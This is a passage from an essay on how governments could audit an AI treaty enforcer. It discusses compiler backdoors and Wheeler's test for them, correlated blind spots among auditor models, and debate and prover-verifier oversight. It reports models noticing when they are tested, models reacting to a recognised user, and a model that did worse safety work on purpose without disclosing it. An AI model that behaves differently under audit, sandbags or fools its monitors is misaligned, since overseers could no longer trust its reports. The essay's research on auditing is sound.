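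The backlog is also growing. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calculates that the models produced 11,813 more findings between early September and early November, while the ledger gained only 15 more entries marked "fixed". The broader count of fixes rose faster, by 208 in about two months, from the 421 that Garrity (2026) reported in September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. At that pace, maintainers would need more than three years to fix the other 4,458 flaws already reported to them, even if AI found no more.

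Some of those flaws may not need fixing. The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but that was only 17% of the total, and the confirmed ones include flaws that somebody had already reported or that maintainers don't intend to fix. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had examined, 19 weren't security flaws, six were minor and nine were still undecided. These reports don't show that the firms' figure is wrong, because they seem to have come through a newer service that leaves the work of checking to maintainers. Garrity also found that, among flaws with severity ratings from both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical and maintainers only 51.3%.

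Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on security flaws, so its criticism isn't disinterested. Organisations with their own security staff also seem to cope better than volunteers. Anthropic reports that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had more than five times as many fixes as usual. KIberblick's publisher, which runs a small AI flaw-finding service, checks every finding and sends maintainers a demonstration of the flaw. It says maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported.

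The ministry in the shutdown case would be closer to the volunteers. Suppose its AI reads the log overnight and wrongly flags one entry in 10,000, which produces 4,000 false alarms. If each takes five minutes to check, the two engineers would need about four weeks, and they have three days before the deadline. They would do better with an AI that gave them its 20 strongest findings, each with the log entry and the meter reading that contradicted it. The Executive Council would also be more likely to look at 20 such findings, and would find it harder to use the false ones as an excuse to ignore the rest.

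Before a maintainer has heard about a flaw, Anthropic's ledger shows only a hash of the details, which works like the sealed envelope for an enforcer's secret rule. An auditor who found a dangerous weakness in an enforcer could likewise publish a hash the same day and the details after the repair. However, the ledger's dates come from Anthropic's own records, so an enforcer's auditors should have an independent body record when each hash arrived.

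### Trusting trust

An auditing AI is also software, and somebody could have tampered with it. Ken Thompson, who helped to create the Unix operating system, described the underlying problem in a 1984 lecture called "Reflections on Trusting Trust". It concerns compilers and works like this:

1. Someone alters a compiler so that, whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password.
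2. They also alter it so that, whenever it compiles a new version of itself, it adds both alterations to the new version.
3. They compile this altered compiler once and then delete both alterations from its source code.

The source code of the password program and the compiler now shows nothing wrong, so reading it would not reveal the secret password. But the compiler file that people use still contains both alterations and copies them into every later version.

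The earlier method for checking that an enforcer runs its published code needed a compiler that nobody had compromised. David A. Wheeler worked out how to test for this in a 2005 paper and a 2009 doctoral thesis. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then uses the resulting compiler to compile the same source code again. The resulting compiler's file will differ from the suspect compiler's file, because the two original compilers translate code differently. But it should behave the same way, so the file it produces should match the suspect compiler's file exactly. If it does, the suspect compiler contains nothing that isn't in its source code, unless the unrelated compiler had the same alteration. Wheeler showed that this worked on GCC, one of the most widely used compilers, with Intel's compiler as the unrelated one.

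The unrelated compiler can have bugs, or even other malicious code, as long as it doesn't contain the particular trick the tester is looking for. A group of small states could therefore choose an old compiler from a company that had never heard of the enforcer and run the test on the enforcer's ordinary code.

AI models could pass on problems in a similar way, because companies use existing models to help build new ones. Treutlein and colleagues say that Claude models write training data and research code for their successors and help to assess them. If the enforcer and its auditor came from the same family of models, both might have inherited the same fault, and nobody would find it by reading their training code. An auditor from an unrelated builder would help, but governments couldn't demand an exact match as Wheeler did, because two uncompromised neural networks can disagree about a borderline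 case. A disagreement therefore gives people something to investigate but doesn't prove that either network is compromised. Agreement is good evidence only to the extent that the two are independent.

### Three auditors with one blind spot

Models from different companies are less independent than they look. In "Correlated Errors in Large Language Models" (2025), Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had four options, models that picked wrong answers at random would have agreed only a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to make similar mistakes, and so did larger, more accurate models from different companies.

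Shashwat Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in "Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" (2025). Accurate models often agree because they are both right, so the researchers designed a measure of similarity that adjusts for accuracy. They still found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Models that graded other models' answers also tended to favour models similar to themselves. An AI auditor might therefore be too lenient with an enforcer built in a similar way.

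Both studies relied largely on exam-style questions, which are very different from audits. Some wrong answers would tempt almost anyone, and sometimes the answer key is wrong and two models that "fail" together are both right. We therefore can't use the 60% figure to estimate how often two auditors would miss the same abuse. But it makes little sense to assume that their mistakes are independent, and that assumption greatly affects the result.

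Suppose three auditors each miss 10% of an enforcer's faults. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a given fault is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Now suppose half of each auditor's misses come from a shared blind spot. Out of 1,000 faults, 50 are in the blind spot, and none of the auditors finds them. Each auditor misses another 50 of the remaining 950, but all three will rarely miss the same one. All three therefore miss about 50 of the 1,000 faults, or 5%.

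| Auditors | Faults that all of them miss |
|---|---|
| Three that each miss 10%, independently | 0.1% |
| Three that each miss 10%, half of it from a shared blind spot | 5.0% |
| Thirty with the same shared blind spot | 5.0% |
| Two with the shared blind spot, plus one unrelated auditor that misses half of all faults | 2.6% |

The last row is the most useful for designing an audit. The unrelated auditor is much worse than the others, yet adding it to two of them leaves about half as many undetected faults as adding 28 more of the same kind. It might be a human reader, an inspector with a power meter or a program that applies fixed rules. It would have to fail for different reasons than the others, though. An engineer who reads only the AI's summary will miss whatever the AI left out.

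Governments could estimate how much auditors' blind spots overlap by giving several auditors the same files with planted faults and counting how often they missed the same ones. This would show which pairs of auditors were worth paying for. The test would probably understate the danger, because nobody can plant a kind of fault they haven't thought of.

### Letting a weaker judge decide

Governments wouldn't have to trust an AI auditor so much if they could check its arguments. Researchers have proposed several ways for a weaker judge, a person or a simpler AI, to check the work of a stronger system. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two strong AI systems argue for opposite answers, and each tries to expose the other's mistakes.

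Suppose the enforcer and the ministry's AI disagree about how much electricity the small state's data centre used, according to 40 million meter readings. The engineers can't add up the readings by hand, but they can settle the dispute like this:

1. The enforcer gives a total for the first half of the readings and a total for the second half.
2. If the overall total is wrong, at least one of the two halves must be wrong as well. The ministry's AI says which.
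3. The enforcer splits that half in two, and they continue in the same way.
4. After 26 rounds, a single reading is left. The engineers compare it with the data centre's own meter.

The engineers looked at only one of the 40 million readings. They didn't need to trust either AI, as long as the ministry's AI tried to find the error and was good enough to succeed.

Few disputes divide so neatly, and experiments with ordinary arguments have had mixed results. In a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, two AI debaters who had read a story argued over a question about it before a judge who hadn't read it. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help, and AI judges 76%, compared with 48%. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested more kinds of questions that year. Debate helped the judges when the debaters had information that the judges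 lacked, but when both had the same information, it didn't consistently improve on letting the judge answer alone. A government usually knows less than an enforcer does, which is closer to the situation where debate helped.

The results look worse as the gap in ability grows. Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) measured how well models of different strengths did in four oversight games, then estimated how often an overseer would succeed against an opponent rated 400 points higher on the scale used in chess. At that gap, the weaker chess player would expect to score about one point in 11. Even with the best use of intermediate overseers, the estimated success rate was 52% in debate and only 10% in a game about finding backdoors in code. These are extrapolations from simple games, but an enforcement AI powerful enough to police every state could be much further ahead of its judges.

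A dishonest debater can also make an argument so long that nobody can find its faulty step. The honest debater may be able to tell that the conclusion is wrong but not be able to show the judge where the argument fails. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras published a form of debate in which the honest side doesn't need much more computing power than the dishonest one. Their mathematical guarantee holds only if small errors in the estimates for individual steps don't change the conclusion. An argument about whether a faint pattern in power readings justified a score of 0.31 might not meet that condition.

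Prover-verifier methods train a strong system to write arguments that a weaker one can check. In a 2024 experiment at OpenAI, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues had a strong model, the prover, solve school mathematics problems. A much smaller model, the verifier, learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The researchers trained the prover to write helpful solutions in some rounds and, in others, wrong solutions that the verifier would accept. The verifier gradually became harder to fool, and people with little time found the helpful solutions easier to check.

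The experiment also showed why this training might be needed. When the researchers trained a model only to get the right answers, people who checked its solutions made nearly twice as many mistakes as before. The clearer prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only for accuracy. An enforcer's designers might accept that tradeoff for its explanations, but they would have difficulty with the training itself. The researchers could tell the verifier when it was wrong because school problems have known answers, but nobody has such answers for thousands of disputed shutdowns.

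### Different behaviour under test

All of these methods depend on the enforcer behaving the same way during an audit as at other times. Current models don't always. Fortune (2025) reports that in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of knowing it was being tested, especially when the scenarios were strange. Anthropic still considered the model safe, but took this as an urgent reason to make its tests more realistic.

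Who is asking can matter too. In August 2026, the non-profit AI lab Transluce published a study of what happens when a model recognises its user, perhaps from an e-mail address or writing style. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found that when the user was a well-known AI researcher or worked for certain AI organisations, leading models could express less confidence about their own behaviour, be less suspicious of potentially harmful requests, and reason more often before answering. The effects varied between models and users, and Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that they were small on average. But newer models no longer mention in their written reasoning that they have recognised the user, as older ones sometimes did, which makes the behaviour harder to detect.

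The effect could be small on average but large in the cases an auditor cares about most. An enforcer might be able to recognise its auditors, since they would probably submit unusual requests from known addresses on scheduled dates. Chiodo, who audits AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objected that random samples of ordinary use don't reveal new problems before they happen. An enforcer's auditors would need both records of real shutdowns, to see what it had done, and tests, to get some idea of what it might do in an emergency that hadn't happened yet.

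The part of the enforcer that turns sensor readings into a confidence score might be easier to test without it detecting the test. This network receives only numbers, so a laboratory could replay the readings from a real shutdown with few signs that this was a test. A general-purpose AI that reads governments' letters and interprets the treaty would have many more clues that it was being tested.

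The auditing AI could also behave differently depending on the task. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Governments should plant faults in the auditor's ordinary assignments as well as in exercises it could recognise as tests. Even then, an auditor's good record with today's models may not carry over to an enforcer. Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but warned that without further progress the company's methods could easily be inadequate for much more advanced systems.

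### Who controls the auditing AI?

Human auditors of AI companies have trouble staying independent of them, and an auditing AI could depend even more on the company that makes it. In August 2026, Anthropic let business customers use its Claude Mythos 5 model to scan their code. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026), customers receive the model's findings but can't use the model directly. This restriction is sensible for a model that could also help attackers, but a government that audited an enforcer through such a service couldn't examine the auditor, and the company could change or withdraw it at any time. If the same company had also built the enforcer, it would be auditing its own product.

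Money creates a similar dependence. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announces a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software. Volunteers who maintain that software can reasonably accept the money, but an enforcer's auditors shouldn't need gifts from its builder. The common fund for human auditors could also pay for several auditing systems, at least two of them from builders that had no part in building the enforcer. Member states should be able to replace any of these systems without the enforcer's consent, for instance if the system misses too many planted faults. A government could also run its own auditing system, using a model with public weights. It might be weaker than the best commercial models, but nobody else could alter it or switch it off.

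People can still check much of what an auditing AI reports, especially if it has to supply evidence with each finding:

| What the auditing AI reports | What people can check |
|---|---|
| A log entry contradicts a local meter | Read the entry and the meter |
| An update lowered the data centre's score from 0.60 to 0.31 | Have a laboratory run the same readings through both versions |
| The enforcer's code has a flaw | Run a demonstration of the flaw on a separate computer |
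| The enforcer treated two countries differently | Compare their rows in the public table |
| Nothing is wrong | Only how often the auditor has found planted faults before |

An accusation is therefore much easier to check than a clean report. A ministry that wants to contest a shutdown can use almost any competent AI, even one it distrusts, because the ministry's engineers can test each finding before presenting it. A major power deciding whether to renew the enforcer's mandate is relying on a clean report, the case in the last row, and should give it much less weight, particularly if all the auditors come from similar models.

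The ministry would also need somewhere to run its AI. In the invented case, the enforcer has just switched off the country's only large data centre, so an auditing AI running there would have stopped too. A cluster too small to be monitored under the MIRI draft could run a capable model, though it might take days to get through 40 million entries. The ministry should keep such a cluster in its own building, with a copy of the auditing AI and the enforcer's past logs already on it. The treaty should forbid the enforcer from shutting it down during a dispute.
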